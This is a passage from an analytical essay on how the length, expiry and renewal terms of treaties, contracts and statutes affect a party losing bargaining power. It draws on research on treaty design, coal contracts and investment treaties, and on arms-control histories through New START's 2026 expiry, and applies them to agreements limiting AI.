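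Negotiating skill therefore matters most while the declining party still has a lot of leverage, which is also when it would want to fix terms for several years. A union that hurries to sign a long contract before AI improves could be outnegotiated and then stuck with the terms. The three-quarters share is invented, and the retail experiment suggests a smaller effect. But there is more room for skill in negotiating a contract with hundreds of clauses than in negotiating the price of a phone. For example, a studio's agent could search a draft for valuable uses of AI that the wording doesn't restrict.

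The side losing bargaining power can do more about a disadvantage in negotiating skill than about the other side's improving fallback. A union can usually use the same negotiating model as the studio and have it check the draft agreement for gaps before anyone signs. A ministry bargaining with an AI company may not be able to do this if the company uses an unreleased model of its own.

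## Statistical studies of treaty length, contract length and shifts in power

Real treaties and contracts show what governments and firms do when the stakes are much higher than in experiments played for tokens. But the terms were not assigned at random, so it is harder to tell what caused those choices.

### Why so many treaties have an end date

If a treaty doesn't mention how it ends, international law presumes that it continues indefinitely and that states may not withdraw. Negotiators who include an end date are choosing to depart from that default. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2009) describes how she studied such choices. She drew agreements at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, a public register of more than 50,000, and kept 145 on economics, the environment, human rights and security. She left out agreements so vague that nobody could check, even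 in principle, whether a state had complied, a test that would also exclude many declarations about AI.

At least two people read each agreement and answered over 500 questions about its design. Koremenos and a separate group judged what problem the states were trying to solve, such as uncertainty about the future or a temptation to cheat. Using separate groups reduced the risk that someone who had just read a five-year term would take it as proof that the states were uncertain. But the sample ended in 1986, so the judges often worked decades after the signing and could have known how events turned out.

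Most agreements in the sample have a fixed term. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book on the project, over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones do. In the 2009 version of the sample, the judges found uncertainty about future conditions behind 80% of the economic agreements and 48% of the environmental ones. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested the link across individual agreements and found that fixed terms were more common where states faced more uncertainty or disliked risk more, and less common where renegotiating would cost more.

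These results support Koremenos's theory that states use end dates to correct a deal once they know how it has turned out. The results don't show whether end dates help or hurt a declining party, because none of the problems she names is an expected shift in power between the parties. Even her category "commitment problem" refers to a government that wants to bind its own successors. Mauritius, for example, signed an investment treaty with France in 1973 partly to reassure investors in case its regime changed. So if two states sign a five-year AI treaty, its short length is weak evidence that either expects to lose power, since they may just be unsure what AI will do.

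Koremenos also examined whether states are more likely to send disputes to arbitrators or courts when their agreements leave more open. She scored each agreement's completeness from its length, precision, annexes, references to other agreements and the complexity of the problem. Completeness had almost no correlation with the use of outside judges (−0.03) when she added up the scores, but the correlation was −0.45 when she combined them by factor analysis, which gives more weight to measures that vary together. The actors' contract fits the second result, since it combines a vague standard with arbitration. But the evidence is not strong, because the result depends on how the scores are combined.

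### Coal contracts and mutual dependence

A power station built beside a coal mine would have to pay more for coal from elsewhere, and the mine would struggle to replace the station as a customer. Either could use this to demand better terms later, so both have a reason to fix terms for many years. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, tested this reasoning on 277 contracts between coal suppliers and US electric utilities. Buyers and sellers signed longer contracts when they had invested more in things that would be worth much less with another partner.

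*The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin* (Kerkvliet and Shogren, 2001) largely confirmed this in another set of coal contracts, although one result contradicted the theory. A harder problem is that the causation could be reversed, because a utility that already expects a long contract can safely build its station next to the mine. *Regulation and Contract Design* (Kacker, 2016) avoided this problem by studying a 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act, which changed how utilities bought coal for reasons outside any one contract. It compared changes at utilities that the law affected differently and again found wide support for the theory.

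The coal results suggest that a party AI is making replaceable will find it harder to get a long contract. If firms sign long contracts because they depend on the other party, studios should become less willing to sign them as they need actors less, even though the actors will want them more. An AI supplier with close rivals might get a longer contract by first building something that works for just one ministry, but only if the ministry would also find it hard to switch suppliers.

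### Investment treaties when one side catches up

In a bilateral investment treaty, two governments promise to protect each other's investors, who can usually take the host government to international arbitration. Many poorer countries signed these treaties when they badly needed foreign money and had little say over the terms. Some have since grown much faster than their richer partners, which makes them the rising parties and their partners the declining ones.

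States rarely renegotiate or terminate investment treaties. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (Thompson, Broude and Haftel, 2019) reports that they had done so with about 300 of more than 3,000. *When do states renegotiate investment agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson, 2018) followed 2,043 treaties and found 177 renegotiations by 2010. Most of the treaties had an initial term of ten years, but about a quarter of the renegotiations took place in the first nine, so a fixed term evidently doesn't stop two governments from changing a deal when both want to.

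Governments were more likely to renegotiate after investors had brought claims against them. Haftel and Thompson estimate that countries facing no claims would renegotiate about 15% of their treaties within thirty years, compared with about 25% where the two governments had faced at least three claims in the previous three years. Claims against other countries did not make renegotiation more likely, so officials seem to have learned what their treaties committed them to only from claims against their own governments.

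Haftel and Thompson found no sign that renegotiation became more likely as the gap in income per person between the two countries changed. This seems to count against the theory that terms follow bargaining power. Huikuri (2022), in *Constraints and incentives in the investment regime*, studied the question using 2,623 treaties from 1962 to 2019, and compared the size of the two economies instead of income per person. Huikuri also asked whether a country that is unhappy with its treaty becomes more likely to act on this as it catches up with the other country.

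| Change in the gap between the two economies since signing | Example | How much one more claim against the initially weaker country raises the yearly chance that the treaty changes or ends |
|---|---|---|
| Grew by about 5% | South Korea and Bangladesh | 0.04 percentage points (could be zero) |
| Shrank by about 28% | Germany and South Africa | 0.2 percentage points |
| Shrank by more than 90% | Austria and China | 0.6 percentage points |

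These effects are small, but so is the chance of any change in a given year. In Haftel and Thompson's data, governments renegotiated about 0.6% of treaties each year. A country can also accumulate many claims. But discontent alone is not enough to make a government change its treaties. Argentina had faced 62 claims, more than any other country, yet it had renegotiated only one treaty and terminated none. Ecuador ended many of its treaties between 2008 and 2010 but kept the one with the United States, which had also led to claims.

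Huikuri analyzed terminations and renegotiations separately and found an effect of catching up only in terminations. Renegotiation was more likely when the initially stronger country had faced claims or was growing quickly. The two studies therefore conflict less than they first seem to, since neither finds that a closing gap leads to more renegotiation. Rising countries that disliked their terms tended to leave. Huikuri's measure is crude, because a larger economy doesn't always mean more leverage over a particular partner, but the pattern matches what bargaining theory predicts for a party whose alternatives have improved.

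A party that is losing bargaining power should therefore worry about how the other side can leave the agreement, as well as what it might demand at renewal. Investment treaties address this by protecting existing investments after one government withdraws, usually for another 10 to 15 years. Actors could similarly ask that payment for synthetic performances based on recordings made during the contract continue after it ends. This would protect past work but wouldn't help actors who hadn't yet been recorded.

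### Measuring a shift in power before it happens

Fearon's theory concerns the power that leaders expect a rival to have, which archives don't record directly. The power the rival later had is a poor substitute. Suppose a state has a 40% chance of winning a war against its neighbour today, and everyone expects that chance to rise to 60% in five years. The neighbour attacks now and cripples it. A researcher who looks only at the state's later strength will see a weak country and miss the expected rise that prompted the attack.

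Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to predict states' future power and used its predictions in place of leaders' expectations. When a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, another state became more likely to start a war against it. This evidence from real conflicts supports the direction of Fearon's argument. The finding depends on leaders having expected roughly what the model predicts, and some surely didn't. War between any two states is so rare that even a large proportional increase can leave the risk low.

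Researchers could study AI agreements in the same way, but they would need forecasts made before signing. Those forecasts would have to cover bargaining power as well as capability scores.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state decides to make, whereas most theories treat a rising state's growth as something that just happens. In their formal model, if rivals can see the investment perfectly, they can deter it by threatening to attack, and peace holds. If they can't, a state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rivals know this and may attack on suspicion.

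Such an attack can be both rational and mistaken. In an invented example, a state would lose 10 units by attacking and 50 by failing to stop a secret build-up, so it does better to attack whenever it thinks the chance of a build-up is above 20%. If the chance is 25%, it attacks, even though three times out of four the target is building nothing. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to be active.

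Better AI also comes from decisions, such as whether to build a data centre or train a larger model, so this argument probably applies to rival states with AI programmes. In the earlier theory and experiments, better information did little to solve a commitment problem, but they covered only shifts in power that were coming whatever anyone did. When a state can still choose whether to cause the shift, letting its rival see that choice may prevent both the shift and the war. Inspections of data centres would then be useful even before two states had agreed on any limit, provided that inspectors could recognise a dangerous project. They would be less useful against progress from new software, which is easier to hide.

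### The deals that never reach the data

A register of treaties contains only what states signed, so it omits cases where a declining party refused every offer or nobody opened talks. The table shows how much this could distort a study's results, using invented numbers for 100 pairs of states that would all gain from a lasting deal.

| | Power shifts slowly | Power shifts fast | All |
|---|---|---|---|
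| Pairs that would gain from a deal | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Pairs that sign one | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Deals still in force ten years later | 40 | 4 | 44 |

When power shifted slowly, 80% of the pairs that could have gained from a deal ended up with a lasting one, compared with only 8% when it shifted fast. Speed would hardly seem to matter in data on signed deals alone, where 88% lasted overall, 89% in the slow case and 80% in the fast one.

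The five pairs that sign despite a fast shift are probably unusual as well. The two parties may have a court they both trust, or the rising party may have paid in advance. Negotiators who copied the length of those treaties without the court or the payment could not expect the same result. Some treaties also last because they require very little of the parties.

Koremenos notes a similar ambiguity in her data. Only about 10% of her agreements dealt with uncertainty about what the other states wanted, and none of the economic or environmental ones did. States may usually know each other's aims in those fields, or such uncertainty may prevent them from reaching an agreement at all. Studies of investment treaties also leave out failed negotiations, because they begin with treaties already in force.

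Bell and Johnson's study is less exposed to this problem because two states can go to war whether or not they have a treaty. But if Debs and Monteiro are right, threats will have stopped some of the most alarming build-ups before they began. The shifts left in the data would then be milder than the ones leaders feared most, and the study could underestimate the effect of a very large shift.

Researchers could reduce the problem for AI by keeping records of talks that collapsed, clauses that one side struck out, and offers that union members voted down. Unions and companies often have these records, but they have reasons to keep them private while still bargaining.

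### How much of this applies when technology moves faster

Germany's economic lead over South Africa took 19 years to shrink by 28%. With changes that slow, Huikuri could reasonably use one observation a year and allow two years for a change in power to affect a treaty. AI improves too fast for that method, since the 2026 jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores would fit between two yearly observations. The ten-year terms that suited investment treaties are therefore a poor guide to how long an AI agreement should last, and applying the percentages in these studies to AI would be a mistake.

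Some of the findings rest on incentives that don't depend on the pace of change. Uncertain parties should still want a date on which they can revise the deal, firms that depend on each other should still sign longer contracts, and a party with better alternatives should still be more willing to leave. Faster change may strengthen that last incentive, but a shift much larger than any in the data could also prevent the parties from signing a deal at all.

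Learning from disputes will probably work less well for limits on AI use. The governments in Haftel and Thompson's study could wait for a claim, learn what their treaty meant and then renegotiate it, because the treaty still mattered by then. A union that waited for an arbitrator's first ruling on synthetic performers might learn what its contract meant only after studios had moved on to uses the contract didn't cover. It would do better to demand regular information about how studios are using AI, starting before the first dispute.

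## Arms control treaties that were renewed, made permanent or allowed to lapse

Arms control treaties resemble limits on AI more closely than investment treaties do, because they restrict a technology that keeps changing and that each side would rely on if the agreement failed. There are too few for statistical analysis, and each one ended or survived for several reasons. But their histories show who wanted to keep the limits as expiry approached, and what both sides did after the limits ended.

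### The naval treaties, 1922 to 1936

In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each keep. Any party could end the treaty for all five by giving two years' notice, but not before the end of 1936. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, covered smaller warships, and most of it expired at the end of 1936.

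The Washington treaty would have continued by default, but Japan gave notice in the last days of December 1934, just in time to end it on the earliest possible date.

Whether Japan was the rising party depends on the period. It had built nearly up to its limits while the United States stayed well below its own, so by 1934 the real gap between the fleets was narrower than the ratio allowed. But American shipyards could far outbuild Japan's once Congress funded the work, and in March 1934 Congress authorised construction up to the treaty limits. In the long run, Japan probably gained more from the cap than anyone. The Japanese leaders who accepted the ratio in 1922 understood this, but by 1934 their opponents controlled the navy and demanded parity, which Britain and the United States refused. Japan had also seized Manchuria and announced its withdrawal from the League of Nations, so it had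 little interest in cooperating with either country. A declining party can evidently abandon a limit that protects it if its domestic politics make the limit seem insulting.

In 1941 Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength to about 30% by 1944. In the shifting-power model, a fall that steep in one period makes a deal impossible, although a ratio of ships is not the same as the chance of winning a war. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. The American oil embargo also pushed Japan towards war, and the embargo might not have happened if Japan had not been fighting in China.

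Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement treaty in 1936 with a clause that let them build larger ships if a country outside the treaty did. In 1938 they used it to raise the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, because Japan would not tell them what it was building. The clause may have kept the three countries in the agreement, but it also made their limit depend on an outsider's actions. AI companies that agreed to hold back until a rival released something better would have the same problem.

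### SALT I: limits that outlasted their term

The Interim Agreement of 1972, which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union could have about 2,360 on land and in submarines, and the United States about 1,710. American negotiators accepted the smaller number because their country had more bombers and led in fitting several warheads to one missile, and the agreement limited neither. The Soviet Union was nevertheless the rising party, because its missiles were larger and could each carry more warheads than American ones once Soviet engineers had mastered the technology.

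No successor was ready when the term ended in October 1977. Each government announced separately that it would stay within the old limits while talks continued, and both did. They signed SALT II in 1979. The US Senate never approved it, but both countries broadly observed its limits until the United States deliberately exceeded them in late 1986. By then, the two countries had limited these weapons for nine years without a treaty on them in force, almost twice as long as the original term.

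The two sides had several reasons to behave this way. They were negotiating in 1977 and expected to reach a treaty. Satellites could count silos and submarines without anyone's permission. Neither government badly wanted more launchers, partly because the agreement limited launchers but not warheads. Together they added thousands of warheads to their existing missiles without breaking any rule. A cap on AI chips would similarly leave developers free to improve their training methods.

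### The Non-Proliferation Treaty becomes permanent

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to make nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Some of them, including Italy and West Germany, did not want to give up that right permanently, so the negotiators set a term of 25 years. A conference would then decide by majority vote whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

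That conference met in New York in the spring of 1995. The nuclear powers, above all the United States, wanted a permanent treaty. The non-nuclear states had more leverage than at any time in the previous 25 years, because a majority vote would decide the treaty's extension and they made up nearly all the members. Indonesia and several others proposed rolling periods of 25 years, which would have given the non-nuclear states the same leverage again in 2020.

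Their threat was weaker than it looked, because most non-nuclear states feared nuclear-armed neighbours and wanted the treaty to survive. More than a hundred countries signed a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension. That assured a majority, so the sceptics could bargain only over what would accompany the extension. The conference adopted the extension without a vote.

In return for giving up their power to withhold renewal, they got a stronger review process and a list of aims, including a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 and early talks on ending the production of material for bombs. They also got a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force. Talks on bomb material have made no progress, and no Middle East zone exists. The last three of the treaty's five-yearly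 review conferences failed, according to the title of a letter in the December 2026 issue of *Arms Control Today*, the journal of the Arms Control Association. The American and Russian arsenals shrank after 1995, but mostly through agreements the two countries had their own reasons to sign.

It is hard to call this a bad bargain without knowing what a vote in 2020 would have produced. The non-nuclear states kept a treaty that made their neighbours less likely to build bombs. But they gave their consent immediately, in return for promises from countries that then no longer needed their votes. A declining party asked to make a limit permanent would do better to get what it was offered before it consents, or to keep a right to reopen the question if the other side doesn't keep its promises.

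Permanence also suits some subjects better than others. The ban in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers nuclear explosives, a category that has barely changed since 1970. A permanent ban on AI systems above a certain benchmark score could be outdated within two years, whereas a permanent ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons might remain useful. Although the treaty is permanent, members can withdraw on three months' notice, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was withdrawing.

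### The Iran deal and its staggered dates

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. A UN arms embargo would end after five years, restrictions on missiles after eight, the cap on installed centrifuges after ten, and the caps on enriched uranium after fifteen. Some monitoring would continue for up to 25 years. Iran was the rising party, because it would keep its expertise, rebuild its economy and gradually regain its freedom to enrich uranium.

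The Iran nuclear deal was designed to lift limits in small steps, as the shifting-power model implies it should, but this did not save it. The United States left in May 2018, before any of these limits had ended. President Trump gave the expiry dates as one reason and also objected to what the deal left out, such as Iran's missile programme. The deal was also his predecessor's achievement. Krepon (2019), in *Disruption and Regression*, counts it among several agreements that Trump abandoned and blames the president's vanity and fondness for disruption. Iran began to exceed the limits a year after the American withdrawal.

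The most unusual rule in the Iran nuclear deal let any party seek the return of UN sanctions by complaining to the Security Council that Iran was breaking its promises. Sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia or China could normally have blocked new sanctions, but neither could use its veto to stop the old ones from returning.

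This power also had an end date, 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany used it on 28 August, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China disputed that the move was lawful. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June. The three European governments had several grievances by then, but the end date helps explain why they acted that summer instead of giving diplomacy another year. When a right to punish is about to lapse, its holder has a reason to use it, even if waiting would otherwise be wiser. An AI supplier would be under similar pressure if its right to suspend a customer ended on a fixed date.

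### New START and its single extension

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed it in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011 after the US Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, carrying at most 1,550 warheads, and both sides met these limits within the seven years allowed.

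Each side could also make eighteen inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. On ten of them, inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design.

New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had a term of ten years and could be extended by no more than five. Both governments read this as allowing only one extension. They could have amended the clause, but the amendment would have needed the same ratification as the treaty. Either side could also withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

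According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), the Obama administration briefly considered extending New START in 2016 but did not raise it with Russia. The first Trump administration tried and failed to bring China into the talks. Joe Biden took office sixteen days before the treaty was due to expire, and on 3 February 2021, with two days left, the United States and Russia extended it for the full five years. The extension did not need another Senate vote, and neither government had a better deal in prospect.

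Cooperation under the treaty broke down before the extension ended. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but promised to respect the numerical limits. Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) describes the treaty as no longer operational by then, but argues that the limits still shaped behaviour because each side expected the other to comply.

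### Russia's offer to keep the limits

On 22 September 2025, President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after expiry if the United States did the same. He said this would help avoid a new arms race and preserve some predictability, according to Meduza's *Putin proposes extending only remaining U.S.–Russia nuclear treaty* (2025). Trump thought it sounded like a good idea, but no negotiations followed. In January he told the *New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires. We'll just do a better agreement." He also wanted to involve "a couple of other players", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026).

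New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump publicly rejected Putin's offer to extend its deployment limits for one year that day, according to Arab News' *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026), but the United States never formally answered Russia. American and Russian envoys reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed these discussions but American officials did not, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). A few days later, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did.

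American officials complained that New START did not cover China, some of Russia's novel long-range systems, or Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. A senior State Department official called Russia's greater number of shorter-range weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". In *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*, Gottemoeller (2026), the treaty's chief American negotiator, welcomed Trump's wish for a new treaty but saw good reasons to keep the old limits for a year while the two sides talked.

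It is unclear which country was gaining bargaining power. The United States had 3,748 warheads in September 2023, about 2,200 more than it could deploy under the treaty, and could load some of the rest onto existing missiles and submarines. Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) reports that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, said the limits had lapsed because Washington wanted to use this reserve. Sputnik is Russian state media and hardly impartial, but the State Department official also mentioned the reserve as an option. Gottemoeller, however, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster in the short run. If both sides believed they would do well in a race, each had less reason to accept a limit. Russia's offer suggests that it was less confident than the United States, or that it had more pressing uses for its money during a war.

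### A rising party outside the treaty

China never belonged to New START, but the growth of its arsenal probably did more to end the treaty than any change between the United States and Russia. US Strategic Command put China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads in March 2026. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection of 1,500 by 2035 and argue that treaties between two countries no longer fit a world with three large nuclear powers. From Washington's point of view, a treaty with Russia alone had come to restrict how far the United States could respond to China.

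China refuses to join a nuclear arms treaty with the United States and Russia until they have made deep cuts. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) summarises China's argument, which is that it has an estimated 620 warheads while the other two have more than 5,000 each, counting retired ones. The argument is reasonable, and it also suits a country whose bargaining position improves every year. Excluding retired warheads, the American stockpile is about six times as large as China's. If China reaches 1,500 and the American stockpile stays the same, the ratio falls to two and a half. A freeze now would hold China at the worse ratio, so the United States would have to offer something substantial in return. According to Trump, China answered his request to stop building by asking whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

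The United States gave up a limit that Russia was willing to keep in order to seek one that China had little reason to accept. It could have pursued both, since a one-year understanding with Russia would not have prevented talks with China. Supporters of letting the treaty lapse can reply that limits on only the United States and Russia gave China no incentive to negotiate, whereas an American build-up might, and events since February have not settled the disagreement.

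### Since the treaty expired

The reported six-month understanding would have run out in August 2026. That month, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"; Kommersant, 2026) reported that Washington had declined to hold a dialogue under current conditions. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

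On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps towards limits. However, Xi's published statement left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, which may or may not be significant. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no timetable and that Putin told reporters it would not force anyone to comply.

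Even the dialogue is not really new. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five original nuclear powers have held one since 2010 without agreeing on any limits. The editorial, published in December, calls the summit a missed opportunity and says no negotiations with Russia or China are under way.

Two days after the summit, Lewis (2026) proposed in *The 700 Club* that each of the three presidents pledge to stay within New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers as long as the others do.

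| | Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | Room left under a limit of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2022) | 659 | 41 |
| Russia (2022) | 540 | 160 |
| China (2025, estimate) | 492 | 208 |
| China, if it loads every launcher | 642 | 58 |

Under the pledge, nobody would have to scrap anything, and satellites could count the launchers. A rising party can accept a limit slightly above its present strength more easily than a freeze, because the limit constrains it little today. But the pledge would also let China add about 40% to its launchers before it restrained anything. Lewis admits that it would not stop China from putting more warheads on its launchers, and presents it as a way to buy time. American critics could also object that Russia and China would together be allowed up to 1,400 launchers.

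A pledge to keep New START's numerical limits without its definitions and inspections is much weaker than the treaty was. Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss the consequences in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. To comply with the treaty, the US Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its large submarines, apparently in a way that it can reverse. Without inspections, Russia won't know if those submarines now go to sea with more warheads. Lewis and Stein also think each side can decide for itself which of its weapons count, now that no shared definitions apply.

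Informal restraint had more to support it after 1977, when the two governments were already negotiating a successor agreement and the treaty on missile defences was still in force. Neither is true in 2026, and each government also has to consider China.

### Did the expiry dates doom these treaties?

Two of the best-known arms control treaties without end dates did not survive, which suggests that end dates were not the main problem. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

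| Treaty | Duration in the text | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | Unlimited | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| INF | Unlimited | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew |
| Washington Naval Treaty | To 1936, then until two years after notice | 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 5 years | 1972–1977 | It expired, but both sides kept to it |
| START I | 15 years | 1994–2009 | It expired, and a successor followed 14 months later |
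| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 2011–2026 | It expired without a successor |

The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, at a time when Russia was too weak to punish it for leaving. It left the INF Treaty because Russia had deployed a missile that the treaty banned, and because China, which had never joined, was building many missiles of the same kind. The concern about China is very similar to the reason Washington gave for letting New START expire. The United States left both the ABM and INF treaties when it thought it would be better off without them, whatever their texts said about duration.

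START I expired in the same way as New START, but what followed was different because both governments still wanted limits. In 2009 they were close to agreeing on a new treaty. Moscow still turned down an American proposal for a short political pledge to cover the gap, partly because only a ratified treaty could allow foreign inspectors into the country, according to Lewis.

The two unlimited treaties lasted about thirty years each, twice as long as New START. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since governments probably choose unlimited duration for agreements they expect to keep wanting. But unlimited duration could plausibly help a treaty last, because withdrawing is harder than letting a treaty expire. American officials had to give notice, state their reasons and take the blame to leave the INF Treaty, while they only had to ignore a letter to end New START. In fifteen years neither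 country used New START's three-month exit, even when relations were at their worst, and Russia suspended the treaty instead of leaving it. Russia had also warned that it might leave START I if the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty, but it stayed when that happened in 2002.

An end date therefore seems to affect when a weak agreement ends more often than whether it ends. It lets the agreement lapse through neglect, and it gives a government that wants better terms a chance to refuse renewal. A party whose bargaining power is falling should prefer limits that continue until someone acts to end them, with a long notice period so that it has more time to respond. Japan had to give two years' notice when it moved to end the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, and Britain and the United States could use that time to start building warships.

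### Where the comparison with AI holds

Arms control treaties and agreements to limit AI both depend on what outsiders can see. Satellite images can show missile silos but not how many warheads are inside, just as they can show a large data centre but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. New START solved this problem for warheads by letting inspectors count them under covers. AI inspectors would need something similar, such as a way to measure how much computing a project had used without reading its code. No such method has a record comparable to the decades of arms inspections.

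Nuclear treaties and AI limits also share the danger of a fast build-up after they expire. New START did not limit stored warheads, so when it expired both countries had reserves they could deploy much faster than they could have built them. A state that accepts a limit on training AI models can use its chips for other work and switch them to training on the day the limit ends. The side with the larger reserve gains most from expiry and knows this throughout the negotiations. New START dealt with part of this problem by capping empty launchers as well as loaded ones. An AI agreement could try to cap total chips, but ordinary businesses need chips and have almost no use for missile launchers.

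Negotiators in both arms control and AI also struggle to define what they are limiting. New START let either side bring questions about new kinds of weapons to a joint commission, but Russia's novel systems were still a grievance when the treaty ended. New kinds of AI systems appear much more often than new kinds of weapons.

### Where the comparison fails

A country that scraps a missile no longer has it, but someone can copy a model's weights onto a portable drive and keep them after deleting the original in front of inspectors, so inspectors can hardly prove that a forbidden model no longer exists anywhere. Copying also makes violations harder to undo, because a stolen or leaked model may already be on thousands of computers, whereas a state can destroy extra missiles. A lagging state that copied a model could gain in an afternoon what China's missile programme gained over many years.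 Limits on chips and data centres therefore have more in common with arms control than limits on models do.

The timescales also differ. New START gave each side seven years to reach its limits, while AI progressed from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 in less than half that time.

Governments own their missiles and earn nothing from them, so a president who gave them up had no shareholders to compensate. The naval treaties were popular partly because battleships were expensive. By contrast, private companies own the leading AI systems and sell access to them. A limit costs these companies revenue, and they can lobby against it at home while diplomats negotiate it abroad. In Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing. To turn that into a limit, each government would have to bind companies that took no part in the conversation, including some that sell the government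 AI systems it relies on.

When private companies own the AI, a court can order them to keep a contract or obey a statute, as long as the government is willing to enforce limits against its own companies. Arms control lacks this advantage, because no court could have ordered Russia to readmit American inspectors.

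## Laws with expiry dates: who gains when renewal is needed

Many statutes contain a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless the legislature renews them. A court can hold an AI company to a statute only while it is in force. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) traces such laws back to colonial America. When the first US Congress debated duties on imports, some members thought an end date was unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that, without one, the president or a single chamber could block the repeal. James Madison also wanted an end date, and Congress included one.

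### How an expiry date moves leverage

Gerry's argument works because passing a law is harder than blocking one. Suppose a 100-member legislature needs 60 votes to pass anything, as the US Senate does for most bills. Suppose also that an existing law requires AI companies to let outsiders test their models before release.

| Members who want to keep the law | If it has no expiry date | If it has reached its expiry date |
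|---|---|---|
| 65 | Stays | Renewed |
| 55 | Stays | Lapses, unless supporters win 5 more votes |
| 45 | Stays | Lapses, unless supporters win 15 more votes |
| 35 | Repealed | Lapses |

In the US Senate, AI companies need 60 members on their side to repeal a permanent law, but only 41 to block the renewal of an expiring one. If 55 members want to renew the law, five of the others can ask for something in return for their votes, such as an exemption for models that companies use only internally. Supporters would have no reason to offer them anything if the law were permanent. The expiry date would matter much less in a legislature with one chamber, no veto and a simple majority rule.

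### Why the fallback matters more than the date

When a law is due to expire, legislators can usually renew it, pass a weaker version or let it lapse. Which version they will accept depends on the reversion, meaning the rules that apply if they pass nothing.

Suppose we rate AI rules from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict). The old law scores 8, which is exactly what its supporters want. A renewal needs the vote of the sixtieth member, counting from strictest to most lenient. That member will accept any bill at least as close to their own preference as the reversion is. The table gives the strictness of the resulting rules. In the middle two columns, supporters write the bill.

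| What applies if nothing passes | Sixtieth member prefers 5 | Sixtieth member prefers 2 | Opponents prevent any vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules (0) | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Weaker, older rules (3) | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| The old law continues (8) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

(The last row assumes that at least 41 members would still reject anything weaker than the old law.)

A moderate member who prefers 5 will renew the old law in full if the alternative is no rules at all. Supporters of the law can therefore gain from having no rules as the fallback, but only if they can force a vote. If their opponents control the timetable, they can prevent a vote and let the law expire.

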